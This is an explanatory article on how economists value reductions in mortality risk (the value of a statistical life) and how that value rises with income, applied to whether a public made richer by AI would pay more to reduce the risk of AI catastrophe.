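# How willingness to pay to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe changes with income

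## How economists put a price on the risk of death, and why income matters

People pay to lower their chance of dying, for example when they buy a safer car or a smoke alarm, and richer people generally pay more. Economists have measured such choices since the 1970s, and governments use the results to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The same measurements are also relevant to whether people will want to spend a larger or smaller share of their income on protection from AI catastrophe if AI makes them much richer.

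An AI catastrophe is an event caused by advanced AI that kills a large share of people, or everyone. Leading AI researchers and companies treat it as a real possibility. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that the world should take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Public guesses at the probability of a catastrophe run from far below one percent to above one half, so economists have to assume a figure and work out what follows. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, sets the chance of immediate extinction at 10 percent in some of its scenarios.

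### The value of a statistical life

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something, here a lower risk of death. Dividing it by the reduction in risk gives the value of a statistical life, or VSL. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the VSL to weigh pollution rules. Its *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100, on average, to cut their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. The group could then expect one fewer death, and its members would together pay $100 × 100,000, or $10 million, which is the VSL. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in risk gives the same figure: $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million.

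The name "value of a statistical life" misleads people. Nobody knows in advance whose death the $10 million prevents, and EPA stresses that the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Most people could not raise $10 million to save themselves. The $100 shows the rate at which people trade money for risk, and that rate holds only for small changes in risk. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) points out that a person's budget limits what they can pay, so they will pay less for each further reduction of the same size. EPA has proposed the plainer term "value of mortality risk", measured in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of dying. The economist Trudy Ann Cameron, in *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life*, suggested "willingness to swap" for much the same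 reason.

The VSL also differs from lost earnings. According to Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, the US government first tried to put a price on the risk of death in Cold War studies of Air Force bombing strategy, which relied mainly on a person's earnings. By that measure, a pensioner's death costs almost nothing. The VSL includes everything a person would give up money to keep, whether or not they work, so in theory it should be larger than future earnings. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, treat an estimate below a person's expected future income or consumption as a warning of error, and recommend using that income or consumption as a floor.

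The EPA's guidance is to use a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, brought up to date, for everyone affected by a rule, whatever their age or income. *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives more recent figures of $8.5 million for the United States and $2.7 million for the world, both in 2022 dollars. These figures matter for policy because, as Hammitt and Robinson report, lower risk of death accounts for over 80 percent of the money value of the benefits of many US air pollution rules.

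### Reading the price from wages

A wage-risk study estimates the VSL from the extra pay workers receive in more dangerous jobs. Researchers match each worker in a large sample to the fatal accident rate in their industry (and, in better data, occupation), then estimate how pay varies with that rate among workers with similar characteristics, such as education and experience. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) did this for Taiwan in every year from 1982 to 1997 and found wages roughly 1 to 7 percent higher for each extra 1 in 10,000 of annual risk. If a worker earning $50,000 a year gets 1 percent more, or $500, for bearing an extra annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the VSL is $500 × 10,000, or $5 million.

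The main weakness is that the extra pay may not be compensation for risk, because dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many other ways and employers can see things about a worker's skill that researchers cannot. In *Revisiting EPA's VSL*, Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2023) describe a check that Black and colleagues carried out at EPA's request in 2003. Black and colleagues assembled 10 commonly used data sets and estimated 80 versions of the wage equation, 40 for men and 40 for women. Only 30 of the 80 showed a positive and statistically significant link between fatal risk and pay. They attributed this to errors in the measure of risk and to the overlap between a job's risk and its industry or occupation.

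The data have improved since. A US census of deaths at work now lets researchers work out the risk for more than 720 combinations of industry and occupation. But Cropper and colleagues also report that, even with risk measured this way, one study's VSL fell by about 60 percent after adjusting for pay differences between industries and occupations. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, attributes "persistent credibility challenges" to unobserved skill, frictions in the labour market and how workers choose when to change jobs. Some doubt that the premium exists at all. In the discussion under *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the blogger sides with the economist Peter Dorman, a long-standing critic of the idea that wages make up for danger, but allows that both of them could be wrong.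 Cropper and colleagues are more hopeful. They consider one study credible because it used randomly assigned safety inspections, which change the danger in a factory for reasons unrelated to its workers' skill.

Even a flawless wage-risk study would cover only working-age people who face accidents on the job. In the United States, more than 90 percent of the people killed in those accidents are men.

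### Asking people directly

A stated-preference survey asks people what they would pay for a described reduction in risk. OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* gives a typical design. Respondents imagine living in a city of 10,000 people where a new measure would prevent one premature death a year. They then either state the most they would pay for the measure or vote for or against it at a stated cost. When respondents vote, researchers show different groups different costs and estimate willingness to pay from the share of each group that says yes. Surveys can include retired people and can ask about cancer or air pollution as easily as about accidents. They also record each respondent's income, so they are the most direct way to see how willingness to pay varies between richer and poorer people. Wage-risk studies seldom show this on their own, because researchers use them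 to explain wages, which are most of a worker's income.

Survey respondents don't actually pay, though, and their answers often hardly depend on the size of the risk reduction. When a risk is small, a person should be willing to pay close to twice as much for twice the reduction. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues note that of 405 VSL studies in a 2011 review, fewer than 20 percent showed even a weak response to the size of the reduction. This makes the VSL unreliable, because it changes with the reduction the survey asks about. Someone who offers $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, and the same $100 to remove a risk of 2 in 100,000, has a VSL of $10 million by the first answer and $5 million by the second.

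A likely cause is that people have no feel for such small probabilities. Pictures help. In one experiment that Cropper and colleagues describe, willingness to pay rose in proportion to the cut in risk when respondents saw the risk as coloured dots on a grid, but not when they only read about it. The better US surveys now routinely use grids. In those that Cropper and colleagues review, willingness to pay always rises with the size of the cut, but it rises in proportion in only two.

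These faults distort the estimated effect of income only if they vary with income. A method that overstates every VSL by half doesn't change the ratio between a rich group's VSL and a poor group's. But the ratio would be wrong if, for instance, poorer respondents took an imaginary payment less seriously than richer ones do.

### Income elasticity and the dividing line at one

The income elasticity of the VSL, written η, is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by one percent. If η is the same at all the income levels in question, the VSL of a group B follows from that of a group A by a formula that Hammitt and Robinson set out, in which Y stands for income:

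VSL_B = VSL_A × (Y_B / Y_A)^η

Hammitt and Robinson show how much the choice of η matters by comparing the United States, where income per head was about $46,000 in 2007, with Sub-Saharan Africa, where it was about $1,900. They start from a US VSL of $6.3 million, so an average American would pay $630, or 1.4 percent of a year's income, to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. If income made no difference (η = 0), the average person in Sub-Saharan Africa would also pay $630, or about 33 percent of a year's income, which Hammitt and Robinson call nonsensical for someone who still has to buy food and shelter. That payment drops to about $128 at η = 0.5, $26 at η = 1 and a little over $5 at η = 1.5.

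At η = 1, the $26 is again 1.4 percent of income. Willingness to pay for a given small cut in risk is the VSL times the size of the cut, so it is proportional to Y^η. The share of income a person would pay is therefore proportional to Y^(η−1). As income rises, this share falls if η is below one, grows if η is above one, and stays the same if η is exactly one.

Suppose a person with an income of $50,000 a year would pay $100, or 0.20 percent of that income, to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The person's income then doubles.

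| Income elasticity (η) | VSL multiplied by | New VSL | Would now pay | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | $14.1 million | $141 | 0.14% |
| 1 | 2 | $20 million | $200 | 0.20% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | $28.3 million | $283 | 0.28% |

The richer person pays more dollars in every row. The differences between rows grow with income, and some forecasts for AI involve much more than one doubling of income. After a tenfold rise, to $500,000, the person would pay about $316 (0.06 percent of income) at η = 0.5 and about $3,160 (0.63 percent) at η = 1.5.

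Whether the dollar amount people will pay or its share of their income matters more depends on how the cost of protection changes as incomes rise. If a rule costs a fixed sum, such as the price of an annual inspection, it gets easier to justify as incomes rise, at any η above zero. But much of the cost of lowering the risk from AI could be income given up because companies develop or release their systems more slowly, and that cost grows with the economy. If it doubles when incomes double, willingness to pay keeps up only when η is at least one.

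Published elasticities range from below one to well above one. Part of this spread may reflect real differences in η, since the theory doesn't require it to be the same for the poor and the rich. Part of it comes from other differences between the groups. Hammitt and Robinson observe that, all else equal, comparing rich and poor people today should give the same answer as following one population as it grows richer. In practice, attitudes to risk, job markets and health care also differ, and the estimate for income can include their effects.

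### What "luxury" means

Economists often ask whether safety is a "luxury", a word that is easy to misread because it can describe either how much of a good people buy or how much they would pay for a fixed amount of it. In textbooks, a luxury is a good whose purchases grow faster than income while its price stays the same. The income elasticity of demand measures how purchases change with income. In work on the VSL, η measures how the amount people would pay for a fixed reduction in risk, say 1 in 100,000, changes with income. In an example that Hammitt and Robinson take from the economists Nicholas Flores and Richard Carson, a rich man may buy far more bread than his poorer brother without being willing to pay much more for the same loaf.

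Flores and Carson (1995), in *The Relationship Between the Income Elasticities of Demand and Willingness to Pay*, worked out how the two are connected for public goods, where one level of provision serves everybody and nobody can buy extra. They had a puzzle in mind. Many people assumed that a clean environment was a luxury, yet surveys rarely found an income elasticity of willingness to pay above one, and some critics took this as proof that the surveys were no good. With a single public good the connection is simple:

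elasticity of value = elasticity of demand ÷ σ

Here σ measures how readily people would accept other things that money buys in place of the public good. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 1.5, which makes the good a luxury. The elasticity of value is then only 0.5 if other goods are a close substitute (σ = 3), but 3 if they are a poor one (σ = 0.5). The surveys and the intuition could therefore both be right. Flores and Carson show that when there are several public goods, one elasticity does not determine the size or even the sign of the other.

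Protection from AI catastrophe is a public good. A rich person can buy a safer car but cannot buy a lower risk of AI killing everyone for themselves alone, so the relevant elasticity for support for a given cut in the risk is the elasticity of value, η. A country's growing spending on safety is therefore weak evidence about η by itself, since people may be buying more safety, perhaps because it has become cheaper.

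## The view that willingness to pay rises no faster than income

Most comparisons between richer and poorer people or countries put the income elasticity of the VSL at about one or below. Governments and international bodies have mostly chosen values in the same range. If they are right, a person whose income doubles will pay at most about twice as much for the same small cut in risk, and someone who is already well off may pay only 50% more after the same doubling.

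The evidence comes mainly from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies because one wage-risk study alone provides little information about the effect of income. Researchers record the VSL from each study and the average income of the people it covered, take logarithms of both, and fit a line through the points. The slope of the line is the elasticity.

### Pooling the wage-risk studies

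Viscusi and Aldy (2002), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, reviewed more than 60 studies of fatal risk and pay from ten countries and put the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) at about 0.5 to 0.6. They took one VSL from each of about 45 studies and estimated six versions of the equation, with 3 to 18 control variables. The elasticity ranged from 0.46 to 0.60, and the 95 percent confidence interval was below one in all six versions.

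Earlier meta-analyses had found income elasticities from 0.46 to 1.66. Miller (2000), in *Variations between countries in values of statistical life*, was near the middle, with an elasticity of 0.85 to 1.00. Miller pooled 68 wage-risk and survey studies from 13 countries, and found that the VSL was typically about 120 times a country's GDP per head. When Viscusi and Aldy reran the equations of four earlier meta-analyses, including Miller's, on their own set of studies, the results fell between 0.51 and 0.61, and Miller's 0.89 became 0.53. They concluded that the disagreement came mostly from which studies each researcher had included, and much less from statistical methods. Their own estimate also depends on their choice of studies, which were all wage-risk studies and mostly American.

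US agencies adopted numbers like these to raise the VSL for growth in real income between the original studies and a new rule. Hammitt and Robinson report that, as of 2011, EPA used a central elasticity of 0.40, the Department of Transportation 0.55 and the Department of Homeland Security 0.47, the last two taken directly from Viscusi and Aldy. In a 1999 analysis of protecting the ozone layer, EPA used its 0.4 to project the VSL, along with income, into the twenty-second century.

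### Correcting for results that nobody publishes

Meta-analyses of the VSL are subject to publication bias, because they can only pool the results that researchers report, and researchers have reason to hold some back. Suppose the true VSL in a country is $5 million. A study with a very large sample might estimate it to within $1 million. A small study with poor data could be off by $10 million, and an underestimate that large would make the VSL negative, which would mean that workers accept lower pay for more dangerous jobs. Few researchers believe such a result and few journals publish it, so the small studies that do appear are disproportionately those that overestimated the VSL.

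Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, tried to remove publication bias from 953 VSL estimates in 68 wage-risk studies, 43 of them American and 25 from 13 other countries. Without this bias, imprecise estimates would scatter evenly above and below the true value, and the average VSL would not depend on the standard error, the usual measure of imprecision. With it, the least precise estimates come out highest. Viscusi and Masterman therefore added each estimate's standard error to the equation alongside income, so that the part of the VSL that rises with imprecision is not attributed to income. The remaining slope on income is the corrected elasticity. Adding the standard error also helps with a bias they introduced themselves, because they had to leave out 72 negative estimates, which have no logarithm.

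For the United States, the correction lowered the elasticity from 0.72 to 0.52. For the other countries, it raised the elasticity slightly, from 1.08 to 1.10, and the widest confidence interval ran from 0.81 to 1.39. Viscusi and Masterman summarise the elasticity as 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above one elsewhere.

The American figure may be a little too low. In most of these studies, researchers calculate the VSL by multiplying an estimated percentage pay premium by the average wage, so the standard error in dollars also rises with the wage. Holding the standard error fixed can therefore remove some of the real effect of income along with the bias. Viscusi and Masterman gave every study its own baseline, so the elasticity for other countries comes from differences among the estimates within each study, for instance between groups of workers on different pay, more than from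 differences between countries.

Viscusi and Masterman had a good reason not to compare American and foreign estimates directly. The average published value of a statistical life (VSL) was $15.6 million outside the United States and $13.0 million inside it, although people in the foreign samples earned about 30 percent less. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that richer people will pay less for safety. They attribute the gap to foreign researchers who judge their results against American estimates and so discard low ones that may well be right.

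To see whether the elasticity depends on income, they also used quantile regression, which estimates the slope separately at the low end, the middle and the high end of the VSLs. The elasticity was 2.58 among the lowest VSLs and 0.35 among the highest. Since VSLs rise with income, this suggests that the elasticity falls as people get richer. The evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge, because something else correlated with income could produce the same pattern, and India and Pakistan were the only poorer countries in the data.

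### What the surveys add

Stated-preference surveys cover more middle-income countries than wage-risk studies do. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, pooled 1,145 survey estimates from 27 countries. With income as the only explanatory variable, the income elasticity of the VSL was 1.05, or 0.94 after they dropped studies with small or unrepresentative samples. It fell to between 0.65 and 0.80 once they controlled for respondents' age, the kind of risk and the size of the risk reduction. A 1 percent larger risk reduction was associated with a VSL about 0.4 percent lower, which reflects the weak response to the size of the risk described earlier.

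The surveys also showed the elasticity falling as people get richer. Masterman and Viscusi found an elasticity of about 1.0 where the VSL was below $2 million. Above that it was lower and roughly constant, at 0.85 without the controls and 0.55 with them. Starting from a US VSL of $9.6 million, the VSL falls to $2 million at an income of about $8,800 a head without the controls and $3,200 with them. The two versions therefore give quite different estimates of what people in poor countries would pay.

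| Income per head | Share of income paid to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, without controls | The same, with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Below $3,212 | 2.3% | 6.2% |
| $8,809 | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| $20,000 | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| $55,980 (United States) | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Masterman and Viscusi recommend the estimate without controls for transferring a VSL from one country to another, because culture, health and other factors differ along with income and that estimate includes their effects. For comparisons within one country, between groups or over time, they recommend the estimate with controls. By this recommendation, which is debatable, the lowest elasticity, 0.55, applies to a rich country that is getting richer.

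Estimates from comparing respondents within a single survey are lower still. Everyone answers the same questions about the same risk in the same country, which removes many of the differences that complicate the pooled studies. Masterman and Viscusi cite a survey in China by Hoffmann, Krupnick and Qin that found an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.6. The lowest published estimates are about 0.1. However, people often misreport their income, and income in a single year is a poor measure of how well off someone is over a lifetime. Both problems weaken the measured link between income and willingness to pay, so these low figures probably understate the true elasticity.

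### The OECD's meta-analysis of 2025

The largest pooled study so far is the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025). It uses 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries, with data from 1970 to 2023. These include wage-risk studies, surveys and studies of what consumers pay for safer products. Few of the studies report the income of the people they covered, so the OECD used GDP per head instead, which is a rough substitute because it can grow while most people's incomes stand still.

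The OECD fitted five models. Estimates from the same study tend to be similar, so all five models give a study with fifty estimates less than fifty times the weight of a study with one.

| Model | What it takes into account besides GDP per head | Elasticity | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (four-level grouping of estimates) | 1.11 | 0.67 to 1.55 |
| 2 | Nothing (three-level grouping) | 1.11 | 0.67 to 1.55 |
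| 3 | Method of the study, age of the data | 1.02 | 0.54 to 1.49 |
| 4 | As model 3, plus a baseline for each country | 1.62 | −1.54 to 4.79 |
| 5 | As model 3, plus a baseline for each year | 1.14 | 0.53 to 1.75 |

Model 5 compares countries in the same year and, like the first three models, gives an elasticity a little above one. Model 4 gives each country its own baseline, so only changes within a country over time can affect the result. It is the closest the OECD comes to a longitudinal estimate, and its elasticity is the highest of the five. The table of results gives it as 1.62 and the OECD's text as 1.4, but the difference hardly matters because the interval is so wide. It is compatible with a VSL that falls as a country grows richer and with one that rises almost five times as fast as income. Eighteen of the 49 countries appear at only one level of GDP and drop out of the calculation.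 The remaining data, about 40 percent of the total, come largely from a few countries where researchers have done many studies.

The OECD's data support an elasticity of about one between countries but do not settle the elasticity over time. Some of its further checks fit less well with the view that willingness to pay rises more slowly than income. With surveys alone, the models that compare countries gave elasticities of 1.33 to 1.45, well above what Masterman and Viscusi found with an older and smaller set of surveys. Wage-risk and consumer studies alone gave 0.71 to 1.35. The elasticity ranged from 1.16 to 2.14 among low- and middle-income countries and from −0.6 to 1.5 among high-income countries, though most of the high-income results were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

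In model 3, however, a VSL based on data one year older was nearly 5 percent higher for a given GDP per head and method. The VSL in the published studies has thus tended to fall over the decades relative to what income would predict. If willingness to pay rose faster than income, one would expect it to have risen. But research methods also changed over those decades, and better data or more cautious statistics could have lowered the estimates without any change in what people would pay.

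### Transferring a VSL from one country to another

Most of this work is meant to help governments and aid agencies weigh safety measures in countries where nobody has measured the VSL. They take a figure from a richer country and scale it down by income, using the formula given earlier. For *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2019), Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe looked for studies from the 172 countries that had counted as low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. They found 26 usable studies from 15 countries, none of which is still low-income.

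Estimates of the VSL in poor countries depend heavily on the elasticity. Viscusi and Masterman start from a US VSL of $9.6 million and use an elasticity of 1.0, which gives an average VSL of $107,000 in low-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income countries. Individual countries range from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda. The low-income average would be $931,000 at their US elasticity of 0.52 and about $1,000 at an elasticity of 2.0.

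Average income in the low-income group was about $620 a year, and neither a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $931,000 nor one of $1,000 is believable at that income. The first has people giving up 15 percent of a year's income to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk. The second is less than two years' income, far below expected future income, which is the floor for a VSL. The average income elasticity between the poorest countries and the richest therefore has to be somewhere near one. This argument is stronger than any single regression because it needs only a rough idea of what poor people could sensibly pay. The elasticity could still be higher among the poor and lower among the rich.

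Robinson and colleagues reached a higher figure by taking VSLs from poorer countries and calculating the elasticity that would connect each one to the US value. The elasticities ranged from 1.1 to 2.6, with a median of 1.4. But the researchers had first excluded as implausible every estimate in which the VSL was a larger multiple of income than it is in the United States. For a poorer country, a larger multiple implies an elasticity below one, so the screening ruled out low elasticities in advance. It also removed some implausibly low VSLs that would have produced very high elasticities. The screening is defensible, but the result is not independent evidence that the elasticity exceeds one.

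International bodies have settled on one. The OECD recommends an elasticity of 1 for comparisons across countries and also for growth over time, so that if real GDP per head grows by 2 percent a year the VSL should too. On that basis it gives the US and world values quoted earlier and two more for groups of mostly rich countries, all in 2022 dollars:

| Group | Base VSL |
|---|---|
| United States | $8.5 million |
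| European Union | $8.4 million |
| OECD countries | $7.1 million |
| World | $2.7 million |

The values for the United States and the European Union are almost the same, although GDP per head is much higher in the United States. The OECD attributes this to factors its data do not capture. Other differences between two rich regions can thus be as large as the effect of income.

Because the elasticity is uncertain, the OECD advises analysts to repeat their calculations with an income elasticity of 0.5 for high-income countries and 1.5 for low- and middle-income ones. Luxembourg's value of a statistical life is $19.2 million at an elasticity of 1 and $12.1 million at 0.5. Tanzania's is about $240,000 at an elasticity of 1 and $127,000 at 1.5.

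*Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent set of values. It is an interim protocol for measures on climate and environmental health, written by World Health Organization staff and outside economists and published in the organisation's *Bulletin* in April 2026. They start with a US VSL of 13.4 million international dollars (a unit that adjusts for differences in prices between countries), or 156 times US income per head. They apply the same multiple to 182 countries, which amounts to an elasticity of 1.0 everywhere. The world average for 2024 is 3.76 million international dollars, which is higher than the OECD's world figure partly because the US starting value is higher.

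Pega and colleagues also project the VSL forward, again with an elasticity of 1.0. Under a middle-of-the-road forecast of economic growth, the world average rises 160 percent to 9.77 million international dollars by 2100. As a check, they also use elasticities of 1.5 for low-income countries and 1.2 for middle-income ones, which cuts the average VSL in low-income countries in 2024 from 0.36 million to 0.06 million. They add that nobody should cite the protocol as the organisation's recommended method, which is still under revision.

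The protocol and the OECD's advice both assume that the VSL rises in proportion to future income, and neither provides new evidence about how it changes as a country grows. The OECD says that less is known about the elasticity over time than across countries, and describes the value of 1 for future growth as "relatively standard".

### What it would mean for spending on AI safety

If willingness to pay still rises no faster than income as AI makes societies richer, they will pay more for safety but not a larger share of their income. In Viscusi and Masterman's figures, the average American has an income of $55,980 and would pay $960 a year, or 1.7 percent of income, to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. At ten times the income, the share is still 1.7 percent if the elasticity is 1. It falls to 1.2 percent (about $6,800) at an elasticity of 0.85, and to 0.6 percent (about $3,400) at 0.55,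 the value Masterman and Viscusi recommend for growth within a rich country.

Suppose a rule slows the development of AI and costs everyone 1 percent of their income each year, which is $560 for the average American today. At a VSL of $9.6 million, the rule is worth its cost if it lowers each person's annual risk of death by about 6 in 100,000. When people are ten times richer, the rule costs ten times as much. It still has to lower the risk by about 6 in 100,000 if the elasticity is 1, but by about 16 in 100,000 if the elasticity is 0.55. So on the lower estimates, a public made rich by AI would be harder to persuade to slow it down than the public is now, provided the danger stayed the same and people valued a risk to everyone as they value a risk to themselves.

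None of these studies covers incomes as high as $500,000. The richest country in Viscusi and Masterman's sample had an income of about $85,000 a head. The decline in the elasticity that they and others report happens mostly at low incomes, and in the surveys it stops well below the American level, so it gives no clear reason to expect the elasticity to fall further, or to rise, at $500,000. Nearly all the evidence also compares different people at one time, whereas AI would make the same people richer. The few studies that have followed one population as its income grew mostly put the elasticity above one.

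## The view that willingness to pay rises faster than income

Some evidence suggests that people whose income doubles will pay more than twice as much for the same small cut in risk. Much of it comes from studies that measured the value of a statistical life (VSL) in one population at different dates. They found that the VSL rose by roughly 1.5 to 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. One explanation from economic theory is that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, while an extra year of life does not.

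### American workers from 1940 to 1980

Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, produced the first national estimates of the VSL in the United States for more than one date. From each census between 1940 and 1980, they took men aged 18 to 45 in full-time work. They matched these men to the fatal accident rates in their industries, using data the Bureau of Labor Statistics had collected from employers, and could do this for 110 of 163 industries. For each census year, they then estimated how hourly pay rose with the fatal accident rate, comparing men of the same age, education, race and marital status in the same state.

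They measured the death rate in deaths per million hours worked. In 1940, men under 31 who had been to high school but not college earned about $1.00 more an hour, in 1990 dollars, for each extra death per million hours. A million hours of work at that extra risk therefore cost employers about $1 million more in wages and led to one more death, so the VSL was about $1 million. By 1980 the premium was $5.35 an hour.

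| Year | VSL if danger adds a fixed sum to pay | VSL if danger adds a percentage to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 1950 | $1.8 million | $1.3 million |
| 1960 | $2.1 million | $1.7 million |
| 1970 | $3.5 million | $2.9 million |
| 1980 | $5.3 million | $4.3 million |

(Costa and Kahn's own summary has $3.7 million for the fixed sum in 1970, but the estimate behind it is 3.474, so two digits have probably changed places.)

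Comparing these values with output per head gives an income elasticity of 1.7 for the fixed sum (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 2.1) and 1.5 for the percentage (0.9 to 2.1). Costa and Kahn repeated the estimates without 1980 because the rules for reporting accidents changed in the 1970s. The elasticities fell slightly, to 1.6 and 1.3.

Jobs became much safer over the same forty years. In 1940 the death rate was 6 times as high in mining as in manufacturing, and 10 times as high in construction. By 1980 it was 2 times as high in mining and 3 times as high in construction. If employers had offered safer jobs but workers' demand for safety hadn't changed, the pay premium for danger should have fallen. It rose, so demand must have grown. This argument doesn't depend on getting the VSL right in any one year, since an error that inflated every year's figure equally would leave the trend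 unchanged.

The elasticity itself is less certain because it comes from only five points. The premium for 1960 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the one for 1970 is barely distinguishable. Costa and Kahn had no comparable data on nonfatal injuries. For 1980, when they could try adding injuries, the premium for fatal risk fell by about a quarter. They argue that most of the remaining errors make the rise look smaller than it was. For example, benefits such as health insurance grew as a share of pay, and more generous compensation for injured workers reduced the extra wage that a dangerous job had to offer.

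Health improved at the same time as output per head, so some of the rise in the VSL may be due to better health. A 65-year-old's chance of dying within a year fell from 3 percent in 1940 to 2 percent in 1980. In Costa and Kahn's own model, young workers who can expect a longer and healthier retirement ask for more pay to risk missing it. Hammitt and colleagues raise a different objection. Their study of Taiwan found an elasticity of at least two in the raw data but below one after correcting for the way workers choose their jobs, and they think the American figure could have the same bias.

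An elasticity of 1.7 changes which past declines in mortality are valued most. The death rate in the United States fell by 4,458 per million people between 1940 and 1960, and by only 1,671 per million between 1980 and 2000. Applying the 1980 value of a statistical life (VSL) to both periods, Costa and Kahn value the earlier improvement at about $23,800 per person a year and the later one at $8,900. If VSL rises in proportion to income, an elasticity of one, both are worth about $10,700. With their own VSL estimates, which rise faster than income, the earlier improvement is worth $6,900 and the later one $11,700, because the people who received the later one were richer.

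### Two surveys in Chengdu

Hammitt, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Valuing mortality risk in China*, report a much steeper rise. Interviewers questioned random samples of adults in Chengdu, a large city in western China, in 2005 and again in 2016. They described a painless preventive treatment that would lower the person's risk of dying in the coming year by 3 or 5 in 10,000, and asked whether the person would buy it at a stated price. They offered a lower price to people who said no, and asked those who refused again if they would take the treatment for free.

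The main analysis excludes people who refused a free, harmless treatment to reduce their risk, because they probably rejected the hypothetical scenario. Among the rest, the value of a statistical life (VSL) rose 25-fold, from about $21,500 in 2005 to $550,000 in 2016. Their median income rose from 10,100 to 36,500 yuan a year, or by a factor of about 2.7 after inflation. If income explains the whole increase in the VSL, its income elasticity is 3.0, or 3.4 when those who refused the treatment are included.

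The very low starting point explains much of this. In 2005 the VSL was only about 15 times annual income, less than the average person could expect to earn in the rest of their life. Hammitt and Robinson found that most studies in middle-income countries estimated the VSL at 60 to 200 times annual earnings. If the 2005 VSL had been 60 times income, the same 2016 VSL would imply an elasticity of about 1.6, close to the American one.

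The opening prices could also have influenced the answers. They were between 5 and 100 yuan in 2005 and between 300 and 5,000 yuan in 2016. People who have no idea what a cut of 3 in 10,000 is worth often take the price they hear as a clue, which would push the 2016 answers up. The researchers presumably raised the prices because they expected people to pay more. Since 63 percent accepted 300 yuan for the smaller cut, willingness to pay must have risen a good deal, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

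But within each survey, richer people were not willing to pay noticeably more than poorer ones. Hammitt and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may take their attitude to safety from those around them, so it changes when a whole city gets richer but differs little between neighbours. Income may be badly measured, since 30 percent of those interviewed in 2016 would not state theirs. Or the comparison over time may be misleading, because other things changed along with income, such as public concern about health risks, which grew sharply after Chinese cities had severe smog in 2013.

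### Comparing low-paid and high-paid workers

Countries change in many ways besides growing richer, so evidence from one place and period is a useful check. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2011), in *Policy Relevant Heterogeneity in the Value of Statistical Life*, compared American men on different wages. They used survey data on 2,036 men between 1993 and 2001 and matched each man to the death rate for his combination of industry and occupation. The survey interviewed the same families repeatedly, so they could account for lasting differences between workers, such as skill, that the data do not record.

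Most wage-risk studies estimate one average wage premium for danger. Kniesner and colleagues used quantile regression to estimate the premium separately at five points on the wage scale, from the 10th percentile (where 10 percent of men earn less) to the 90th. They then multiplied each premium by the wage at that point to get a value of a statistical life (VSL).

| Position on the wage scale | Average family income | VSL | Reported elasticity |
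|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $33,583 | $3.5 million | 2.24 |
| 25th percentile | $43,478 | $4.9 million | 2.04 |
| 50th percentile | $57,768 | $7.6 million | 1.76 |
| 75th percentile | $75,762 | $14.6 million | 1.20 |
| 90th percentile | $117,792 | $22.0 million | 1.23 |

Kniesner and colleagues estimate that the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) averages 1.44. They think pooling studies gives a lower figure because each study contributes only one average VSL, which hides the differences between its low-paid and high-paid workers. They recommend that agencies raise the VSL at least in proportion to income.

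The steady fall in the elasticity from 2.24 to about 1.2 is weak evidence of a real trend, because Kniesner and colleagues took the elasticities from a straight line drawn through the five VSLs rather than measuring them at each wage. The line reaches a VSL of zero at a family income of about $20,000, and the elasticity along any such line starts high and falls towards one. The elasticities calculated directly from one row of the table to the next are 1.4, 1.5, 2.4 and 0.9, with no clear trend. The elasticity from the bottom row to the top is about 1.5.

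The 1.5 estimate also has a wide margin of error. Men at the 90th percentile earn about four times as much an hour as men at the 10th, so their VSL would be four times as high even if danger raised everyone's pay by the same percentage. The rest of the gap comes from the premium for each extra death per 100,000 workers, which rises from 0.20 percent of pay at the 10th percentile to 0.30 percent at the 90th. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.11 to 0.12 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The rise also depends on how the model treats lasting differences between workers, and it disappears with the model's strongest allowance for them.

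### When necessities come first

Evidence from poor countries is scarce, but there is reason to expect a high elasticity there. Hammitt and Robinson point out that people on very low incomes spend most of their money on food, shelter and basic health care, which keep them alive more cheaply than most safety measures would. Paying for a further small cut in risk would mean spending less on food. As incomes rise, people have more left over after buying necessities to spend on safety, so their willingness to pay grows faster than income.

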